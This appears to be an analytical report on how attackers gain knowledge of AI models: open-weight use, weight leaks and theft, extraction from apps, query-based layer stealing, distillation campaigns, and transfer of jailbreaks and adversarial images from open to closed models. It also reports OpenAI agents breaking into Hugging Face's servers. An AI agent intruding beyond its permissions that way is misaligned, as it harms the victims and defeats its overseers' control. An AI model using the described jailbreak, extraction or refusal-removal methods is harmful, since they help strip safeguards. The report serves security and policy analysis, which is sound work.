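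Price explains much of the appeal. According to the House report, American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Because of such price gaps, open models' share of tokens overstates their share of spending. If closed models cost ten times as much per token, open models with 60% of the tokens would account for only 13% of the money.

Companies also value being able to adapt a model. Airbnb told the investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 76% of respondents expected their organizations to use more open-source AI over the next several years, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). These are expectations rather than measurements of use, but they point in the same direction as the other figures.

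Downloads are harder to interpret. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, but a downloaded copy may serve millions of customers or sit unused on a student's laptop. Altered copies are also common. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models. The term is the usual label for models whose refusals someone has removed.

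These figures suggest that public weights underlie between a sizable minority and a majority of language-model use, depending on the market, which undermines a general claim that real attackers lack the weights. They exclude closed products that use a public safeguard model, because token counts record only requests to the main model.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Companies will use open models for more demanding work as those models improve. The time by which open models lag behind closed ones roughly indicates when a task that now requires a closed model will be possible on weights that attackers also have.

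In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4 months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the lag in hacking skills at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with the closed ones that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases.

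The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The best open model of the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier. The longer figure comes from simulated networks in which the model must carry out an entire attack. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking.

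Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that the larger gap on long attacks is a sign that open models can look strong but sometimes lack closed models' ability to generalize. AISI is more cautious, since it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks and couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

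AISI also warns that its tests cover only cyber skills and should not be used to draw conclusions about other abilities. The lag could be quite different for biology or customer service. The results do not show whether open models will soon catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights in late July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. On the same simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

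The difference was greater on 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The leading closed models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 did so for none. These results are preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on that one set of flaws. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

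The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In AISI's earlier tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got around this. For this kind of misuse there is almost no worst-case gap, because ordinary requests already succeed and full knowledge could add very little.

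### Why a release cannot be undone

A company that hosts its own model can respond to a new attack by retraining the model, withdrawing it, adding a filter or banning accounts. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

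Moonshot can't withdraw Kimi K3 once people have downloaded it. It can publish a safer version, but an attacker can keep using or sharing the old one on machines Moonshot can't monitor. AISI therefore calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible".

Attacks improve over time, and an attack that works on a fixed model today will still work on it next year. The measured worst case for a published model can therefore only stay the same or get worse. For example, a later attack completely broke a defense that resized images at random. If its designers had published a model based on their own tests, they couldn't have withdrawn it once that attack appeared.

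Before publishing a model's weights, a developer therefore has to consider the best attack that anyone will find, possibly years later, while the model is still useful. Attackers have little reason to use the model once a more capable open model with equally weak safeguards is available, but any harm the older model can help with remains possible.

An operator that builds a product on public weights has an advantage over the developer because it controls the copy its customers use. It can replace the model or add a filter, so that the attacker's practice copy no longer matches the product. AISI lists as a benefit of open models that a provider can't change or withdraw them once someone depends on them. But the operator then has to notice when a model has become easy to attack and replace it without waiting for the developer.

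In 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, used conversation to get around the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, and the model produced dangerous information about weapons and cyberattacks. Mindgard reported this to Moonshot and, according to CBS News, received no reply. Even a prompt reply could have improved only the next version, because a developer can do little about copies people have already downloaded.

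Because an attacker who has the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, some developers try to leave out the dangerous knowledge. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. In October, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not last if someone fine-tunes the model on what was removed. The realistic test is therefore to try that fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did with its own open-weight model.

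### The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

Governments could change how many products run on public weights, and in July 2026 the US government seemed close to doing so. Officials discussed sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had increased the pressure to act. White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs.

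On July 24 a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reported that the letter had 77 signatories by the time Anthropic responded three days later. By August 3 it had more than 270. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed after the letter was first published, which left Anthropic as the only leading AI developer to decline.

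The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they think outside researchers will find and fix more flaws in models they can examine, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. That same month, Hugging Face became an example of a defender using open-weight models. It used them for part of its investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified the work as an attack.

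Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that his company had never called for a ban. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chips, and action against large-scale distillation. He also doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone make a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defense takes years.

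Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from cheap models. The signatories are right that public weights help researchers find flaws in defenses. An operator can then install the improved version, but someone who wants to misuse the old one will keep it.

The US government decided against restrictions for now. On August 4 the White House told AI companies that its new voluntary safety-testing program would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and warned that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth". Later that month the White House listed 15 critical technologies, and open-weight AI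 was not among them (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

Congress has considered narrower rules on what the government itself may buy. A House bill introduced on October 1 would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would stop the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese developers, including versions fine-tuned or distilled from them by others. Neither was law in mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). If they pass, government suppliers will have to know which base model their products use, and many would probably switch to closed models or to American open ones, whose weights attackers could still download.

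The House report of November also recommends building up American open models as an alternative to Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law, in exchange for releasing capable open models on a regular schedule. Both proposals would increase the number of products whose weights are public.

China could reduce the supply of public weights more than the United States could. On October 16 its Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring an export license for the weights of any large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, has at least 2 trillion weights, or places in the world's top ten on some public ranking. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, and the closest used about a fifth of that compute, but four models, including Kimi K3,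 exceeded the size threshold. The ranking condition is vague enough to include many more.

These rules may prove mild. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, says open-source releases will get automatic licenses. The rules were still a proposal in early December and would exempt models that are already public, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. However, Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model in November without the weights.

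Use of public weights will probably keep growing because the models are cheap and neither government has stopped companies from using those already available. The most capable Chinese models are less certain to remain open. If more developers follow Alibaba in withholding theirs, attackers will have complete knowledge of many ordinary products but not of the most advanced systems.

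## How do closed weights and the details of defenses get out?

A company that keeps its weights private can still lose them, or lose other information that helps an attacker. The table lists the five main routes. Only the first two give an attacker the full weights, and with them the gradients and private trials that a white-box test assumes.

| Route | What the attacker gets | What usually stays hidden |
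|---|---|---|
| Theft or leaking of weights | The whole model, to run, study and retrain | Filters and checks that run outside the model |
| Extraction from an app or device | The whole of the model on that device | Anything on the company's servers |
| Copying through queries | Exact values for a small part of the model, or an imitation of its behavior | Nearly all the real weights |
| Leaked source code | How the product handles tools, permissions and checks | The weights |
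| Unauthorized use of a restricted model | The model's answers, until the company cuts off access | The weights and the code |

### Weights that leaked

NovelAI, which sells AI-written stories and AI-made pictures, had a breach on October 6, 2022. The files that people passed around held the weights of the company's image generator as well as source code, though the copy of Wikipedia's article at iiab.live mentions only the source code. Hobbyists soon used the weights to make new models.

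In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. The French company Mistral then confirmed that Miqu was one of its older models and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. In a study of how to secure weights, the research organization RAND (2024) cites the LLaMA and Mistral cases as "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a top model leaking irreversibly.

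In both of those leaks, someone who had received the weights legitimately passed them on, and neither leak seems to have required breaking into a computer. Keeping the weights secret therefore depended on every recipient being careful.

As of late 2026, no company or government appears to have confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The known thefts from leading companies involved other information. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

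The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no state has taken any weights. A thief can copy a file without changing the original, so the owner may never notice. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the advanced state attacks they knew about never became public. The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence that the weights of recent frontier models are not circulating among ordinary criminals, because a file that thousands of people can download is hard to keep secret.

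How much a theft narrows the gap between real attackers and worst-case tests depends on the thief's motive. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short personal post, argues that a state would gain little by publishing a stolen model or selling public access to it. Publication would harm the state diplomatically, and the original developer could serve the model more cheaply. Open models only a few months behind the frontier also lower the price a stolen one could fetch. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be worth more, especially if it speeds up AI research. On this reasoning, a state that steals weights will probably keep them to itself, which would turn its own attackers into full-knowledge attackers without helping anyone else. A leak by an ideologically motivated hacker would give the weights to everyone.

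Non-frontier models can also be worth stealing. SecurityWeek gives the example of a bank's fraud model, whose stolen weights could show a criminal how the bank detects fraud and how to evade detection. Spam and phishing detectors carry the same risk. The weights of these models are useful mainly for evasion, which is what a worst-case test measures.

### How well companies protect their weights

The size of frontier models makes them slower to steal. RAND puts them at terabytes, and a company can limit how fast data leaves the machines that store them. At a limit of one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to copy out. Half a million lines of source code, at roughly 40 characters a line, would take less than three minutes, and a small fraud detector could also be copied quickly.

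RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. The experts rated how feasible each method is for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
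|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Each rating describes a single operation against an average technology company, so a method with a low rating can still pose a high risk over time. If a hypothetical operation had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

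Most leading developers have made written commitments to secure their models' weights. In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 11 companies' policies covered weight security. The commitments differ in scope. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Google DeepMind's plans extended only to SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic promised to protect later, more capable models against theft by states. According to the same commentary, that promise is hardly credible without a more detailed plan.

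Anthropic tightened security for its strongest model in May 2025 to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that target the company specifically. That roughly matches SL3, the level at which *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the frontier companies in 2026. This placement is one commentator's judgment, and outsiders can do little to check it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write down requirements for the highest level, appeared only in 2026.

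If the estimate is right, a company that sells access to a frontier model can reasonably assume that most criminals don't have the model's weights, but it can't assume the same of the most capable states.

### Models inside apps and devices

Many apps run a model on the user's phone because this is fast, works offline and keeps personal data on the device. It also means that every user gets a copy of the weights. An Android app is a compressed archive that anyone can open, and the model files inside have recognizable formats.

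For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found machine learning models in 1,468 of them. Of those, 41% did not protect their models. The rest used encryption or other protection, but the researchers could extract models from 66% of them by running the apps and watching what they did. If that rate held for all the protected apps, an attacker could have taken models from about four in five of the 1,468 apps. Many of the models were used for security tasks, such as recognizing faces, reading bank cards and detecting malware.

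In another 2021 study, Yujin Huang, Han Hu and Chunyang Chen attacked such models. Many apps used fine-tuned versions of public models, so the researchers identified the public model closest to each app's own and built adversarial examples on it. The attacks succeeded against all ten apps in the experiment. An attacker may therefore not need to recover every detail of how a company trained its model.

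Apple's NeuralHash is the clearest case of people extracting a model and then tailoring attacks to it. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before the photos were uploaded to iCloud. A neural network on the device would turn each photo into a short code, designed to be the same for slightly altered copies. Apple would then compare these codes with those of known illegal images.

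An early version of the network was already in Apple's operating systems. On August 18, less than two weeks after the announcement, a developer published a way to extract it. Within hours a researcher had produced two unrelated images with the same code. Within days others had released tools that used the network's gradients to alter a harmless picture until it matched a chosen code. Anish Athalye, a co-author of the work on obfuscated gradients, released one of these tools. In 2022 Lukas Struppek and colleagues also showed that slight changes to an image could give it a different code, so that it would escape detection.

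Apple replied that the extracted network was not the final version. It had also planned to require about 30 matches before acting, and to run a second, secret check on its servers. This check could have caught many of the false matches, since the attackers could not compute its gradients. It would not have helped against the evasion attack, because an image that escapes the first check never reaches the second. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

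App makers can protect a model by encrypting it, which Apple has supported since 2020 with a key that the device fetches from Apple. They can also run some of the computation in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software on the device cannot read. These environments often have too little memory or speed for a whole model, so designers may protect only some of its layers. Encryption has a more basic limit because the device must decrypt the weights to use them, and the attacker owns the device. The Android counts are five years old, and current apps may be better protected. But a company that needs to keep a detector's weights secret from determined users should still run it on a server.

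### What queries can recover exactly

An attacker who can only query a model can sometimes calculate part of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this, with OpenAI's permission, to models the company was selling at the time.

Their method uses the last layer. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. It calculates the scores as follows:

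*z = W · g(p)*

Here *p* is the input text, and *g(p)* is a list of *h* numbers that the earlier layers produce from it. *W* is the table of weights in the last layer, and *z* contains one score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. In the smallest LLaMA model, *h* is 4,096 and *l* is 32,000.

Because *l* is so much larger than *h*, the scores cannot vary freely. Each set of 32,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 columns of *W*. The attacker therefore proceeds in three steps:

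1. Collect the scores for many random inputs, more than *h* of them.
2. Count how many of these sets are truly independent. The count stops rising at *h*, which reveals the width of the model.
3. Break the collected scores down with a standard technique from linear algebra. This yields *W*, except that an unknown *h* × *h* table has mixed its columns.

Commercial services didn't reveal the score of every token, but they showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen ones. By combining these two features over millions of queries, the researchers could reconstruct the remaining scores.

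| OpenAI model | Width (*h*) | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two larger models. To protect the weights, the researchers estimated the cost of extracting the last layer of three models but did not extract it.

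The stolen layer is a small part of a model. It would make up about 2% of the weights in the smallest LLaMA model (131 million of roughly 7 billion) and 0.4% in the 65-billion-weight version. An attacker can't compute the gradient for an input from this layer alone, because that calculation runs through every layer. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract earlier layers. Other researchers have recovered entire networks from queries, but only small ones of a simple type. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

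Queries can also reveal the rules a service uses to pick each token from the model's probabilities, as *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) shows. In the worst case, this takes about 400,000 queries, which would have cost between $0.80 and $40, depending on which of the four versions of GPT-3 was used. Knowing these rules helps an attacker build a similar product but reveals little about the defenses.

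### What distillation only imitates

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims of model stealing, accuracy and fidelity. A copy has accuracy if it performs as well as the original at some task, and fidelity if it gives the same output for every input. Distillation, which trains a copy on the original's answers, mostly gives accuracy. An attacker needs fidelity on unusual inputs, because adversarial examples are rare inputs on which the original goes wrong. A copy that matches the original on every ordinary question may still differ on these. The attacker can compute a distilled copy's gradients, but they are the gradients of a surrogate model rather than the original.

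Copying a small model this way can be cheap. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) imitated commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that search engines can find texts with similar meanings. Generating the training data cost about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's, and the researchers estimated that such a theft would cost less than $300 in total. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it and the thief's model were both built from BERT, a public language model from Google. Cohere's link to BERT was visible in the public file used to split text into tokens. The researchers advise companies to start from a model that outsiders cannot guess.

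Distilling a frontier model takes far more data. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It says they have done this through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also back the White House's accusation against Moonshot, saying it used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

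According to the agencies, the companies avoided detection by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and spreading requests over many accounts and cloud providers. They also hid their location through a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If one path was blocked, software automatically switched to another. The companies used some requests to try to obtain the models' chains of reasoning, which are especially useful for training. In October, researchers at the security company Xint reported a flaw that could have made this cheaper. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, explains that the flaw was in OpenAI's compaction process and let reasoning traces move from one model to another.

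Some details of the warning are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release those two models until August and September 2025. The warning also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot copied, though OpenAI had published its weights. These errors weaken the account of which models were used to train which others. The broader claim has other support, since Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation earlier in 2026.

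In an April 2026 memorandum, White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that models made by distillation do not match everything the originals can do, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also warned that distillers can deliberately leave out the safeguards. Such an imitation may be good enough for someone who wants to misuse a model rather than attack the original.

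Providers can make the copy worse. The three agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further measures, such as limiting the depth of reasoning or quietly switching the account to a weaker model. These measures should also make the copy a poorer surrogate, because it would behave less like the model other customers use. But they only work if the provider spots the distiller, and someone copying a small classifier with a few hundred dollars' worth of queries would be much harder to notice than a company collecting billions of tokens.

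### Leaked code and stolen prompts

Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, through a packaging error. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) dates the leak to March 31, 2026. In April, the company was still trying to contain it and asked for the removal of more than 8,000 copies. According to Futurism's *Rules For Thee*, Anthropic said the leak exposed neither customer data nor the model's weights.

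Leaked code from Anthropic exposed how the company gets its model to act as an agent. A security specialist quoted by CPO Magazine counted about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files, with around 40 tools that the agent may use only under certain permissions. Someone planning a prompt injection could learn from such code which actions need the user's approval and what the program checks first. Anthropic had already shipped the program to customers' computers in a hard-to-read form, so a patient attacker could have worked out some of this without the leak.

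Nobody has published a measurement of how much the Claude Code leak helped attackers. The closest evidence is the MELON test, where the search attack did better once it had the paper and code, though a large product has more layers than MELON and its developer can rewrite them. In November 2025 the AI music company Suno had a security incident that exposed mainly outdated code, according to its statement in Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. Attackers learn little about current defenses from old code if the company has changed them, but leaked weights remain an exact copy for as long as the company uses that model.

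Details of a defense are harder to contain than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to know-how, meaning the methods and designs that improve AI systems. It lists 44 ways know-how can get out, compared with 38 for weights. A few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to leak it, and many employees need it to do their jobs. The main remedy is to divide the know-how so that few people hold all of it. At the two highest levels, this may require isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work.

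The study is about valuable research methods, but much of it applies to defenses too. A blocking threshold is a single number, and a filter's written policy may fit on one page. Many companies will find it easier to assume that attackers know such details than to impose this kind of secrecy on their staff.

These details can also get out through theft from a supplier. A product normally sends its system prompt to the model with each request, so anyone who can read the requests can read the operator's instructions. In November 2026 the routing service OpenRouter dropped three hosting companies after researchers found that attackers had been stealing prompts from them for months. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that OpenRouter also removed 125 endpoints (connections to hosted models) from its list of endpoints eligible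 for a promise not to retain data. Stolen prompts could help an attacker even if the product's model has public weights.

AI agents can also steal private code. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Using a restricted model without permission

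In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. The same day, an unauthorized group reached the model through access Anthropic had given an outside contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this perhaps the most significant of several security lapses at the company that spring. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8000 times* notes that an error in Anthropic's content management system had revealed information about Mythos a few days before the Claude Code leak.

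Neither incident is known to have exposed the model's weights. The unauthorized users were black-box attackers with early access, which Anthropic could end.

Even black-box access to an unreleased model can help intruders. The search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* typically needed fewer than 50 queries when it succeeded, so a few hours might be enough to find prompt injections that work on a new model. The intruders could use those injections against the model's first customers unless the developer retrained the model or added defenses before the general release.

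## Do attacks built on an open model work on a closed one?

An attacker who can't get a company's weights can still try a transfer attack built on an open-weight model. In recent tests, success rates for these attacks ranged from almost zero to more than 80%. They succeed most often when the two models have a common origin, or when the attack only has to change what the target sees, not overcome a refusal.

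### Why two models share weaknesses

Suppose that a very simple classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of either +1 or −1 and adds up the results. An attacker who has these weights can shift every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the total. An attacker who has only a surrogate must follow the surrogate's weights instead. If the two models agree on a share *p* of the weights, the attack keeps this fraction of its full effect:

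*2p − 1*

At 55% agreement, 82,500 of the shifts lower the target's total and 67,500 raise it, so a tenth of the effect remains. With so many pixel values, a tenth may be enough to change the answer. At 50%, which two unrelated models would reach by chance, the shifts roughly cancel out.

Real networks are far more complicated, but researchers explain transfer in similar terms. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main theories from image research. One links transfer to how similar the two models' gradients are. Another is that different models learn the same fragile patterns, which help them sort ordinary images but are easy for an attacker to alter. Models trained on similar photographs would learn many of the same patterns even if their designs differ.

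For text, Ball and colleagues linked transfer to refusal. A harmful request tends to shift a language model's internal activations in a particular direction, and pushing them back makes a refusal less likely. The researchers generated 10,000 GCG strings for each of four small open models. The strings that transferred best were mainly those that pushed the activations furthest from refusal. Strings also transferred better from Llama 3.2, which had stronger safety training, to Qwen than the other way round. This is a disadvantage for attackers whose open model is easier to jailbreak than their closed target.

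In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared all 380 pairings of 20 open models. They counted two models as similar if both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer varied among dissimilar pairs, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

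An attack is more likely to transfer if the attacker uses several surrogates at once and keeps only changes that work on all of them, because it then relies less on the quirks of any single model. The target's defenses make transfer less likely, as adversarial training did in the tests by Djilani and colleagues. The attack must also get past any filter that the surrogates lack. If 30% of attacks would work on the model and the filter lets 20% of those through, 6% succeed.

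### From digit classifiers to chatbots

Biggio and Roli note that researchers showed that attacks transfer between older learning algorithms before they showed it for deep networks. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues attacked handwritten-digit classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They trained surrogate models on the services' answers and used those models to build adversarial images. The services misclassified between 84% and 96% of the images.

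In 2023 Zou and colleagues did something similar with text, optimizing GCG strings on Vicuna and other open models and then sending them to commercial chatbots. Counting a request as a success if any of the strings worked, the success rate was more than 80% on GPT-3.5, about 50% on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% on Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why the strings worked so well on GPT-3.5.

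Later attempts also produced uneven results. *TAO-Attack* (2026) repeated the procedure with a stronger method, again using Vicuna as the surrogate. Its attacks succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models stayed low.

### Why some altered images transfer and others don't

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether images optimized to jailbreak some models would also jailbreak others, using more than 40 open models that take both images and text. An image optimized on one or more models jailbroke those models but almost never any others, even others with the same vision component or language model. Jailbreaks transferred only partially, and only between stages of the same model's training or between models with slightly different training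 data. Optimizing an image on more models improved transfer when all of them closely resembled the target.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) found much the same for newer closed models. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of the test requests without an attack and to 26% with an image built on Qwen2-VL-7B. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. The researchers attribute this to the small size of their surrogate model, but they lacked the computing power to test this with a much larger one.

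Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had far more success with a different goal in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. They altered photographs so that a model would describe another scene, such as a market, and counted an attack as successful if the description was close enough to the model's description of the intended scene. They built the attacks without querying the targets, using as surrogates three public versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The table compares their method with M-Attack, an earlier method that used the same surrogates.

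| Closed model | M-Attack (2025) | Nie and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 85.7% |

The attackers knew the same amount about the targets in both columns, so the improvement came entirely from a better method. Earlier attacks matched the altered image to the intended scene only at the surrogate's final layer. Nie and colleagues matched it at several late layers, varied the surrogates at random during the search, and penalized changes on which the surrogates disagreed. The attack needs fairly large alterations. Cutting the perturbation bound from 16 to 8 lowered average success on six models from 81.4% to 47.7%.

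The different goals probably explain much of the contrast with Schaeffer's results. Vision components learn from similar collections of pictures and captions, so a picture that looks like a market to one will often look like a market to another. Refusals come from later training, which each company does in its own way. An attack that changes only what a model sees won't make a chatbot answer a forbidden question, but it can do serious damage where a decision depends on the picture. In a content moderation test, GPT-5.5 recognized 76.3% of unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% afterwards. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help, and in one test it raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%.

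### Text jailbreaks on newer closed models

Text jailbreaks have had more moderate success on closed models. *JailBound* (2026) built attacks on Qwen2.5-14B and used them unchanged on models from other companies. *NeuroStrike* (2025) used Google's open Gemma-3 as a stand-in for the company's closed Gemini models, which have a similar architecture and training.

| Surrogate | Closed target | Attack success |
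|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Gemma-3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 49.2% |
| Gemma-3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7% |
| Gemma-3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.7% |

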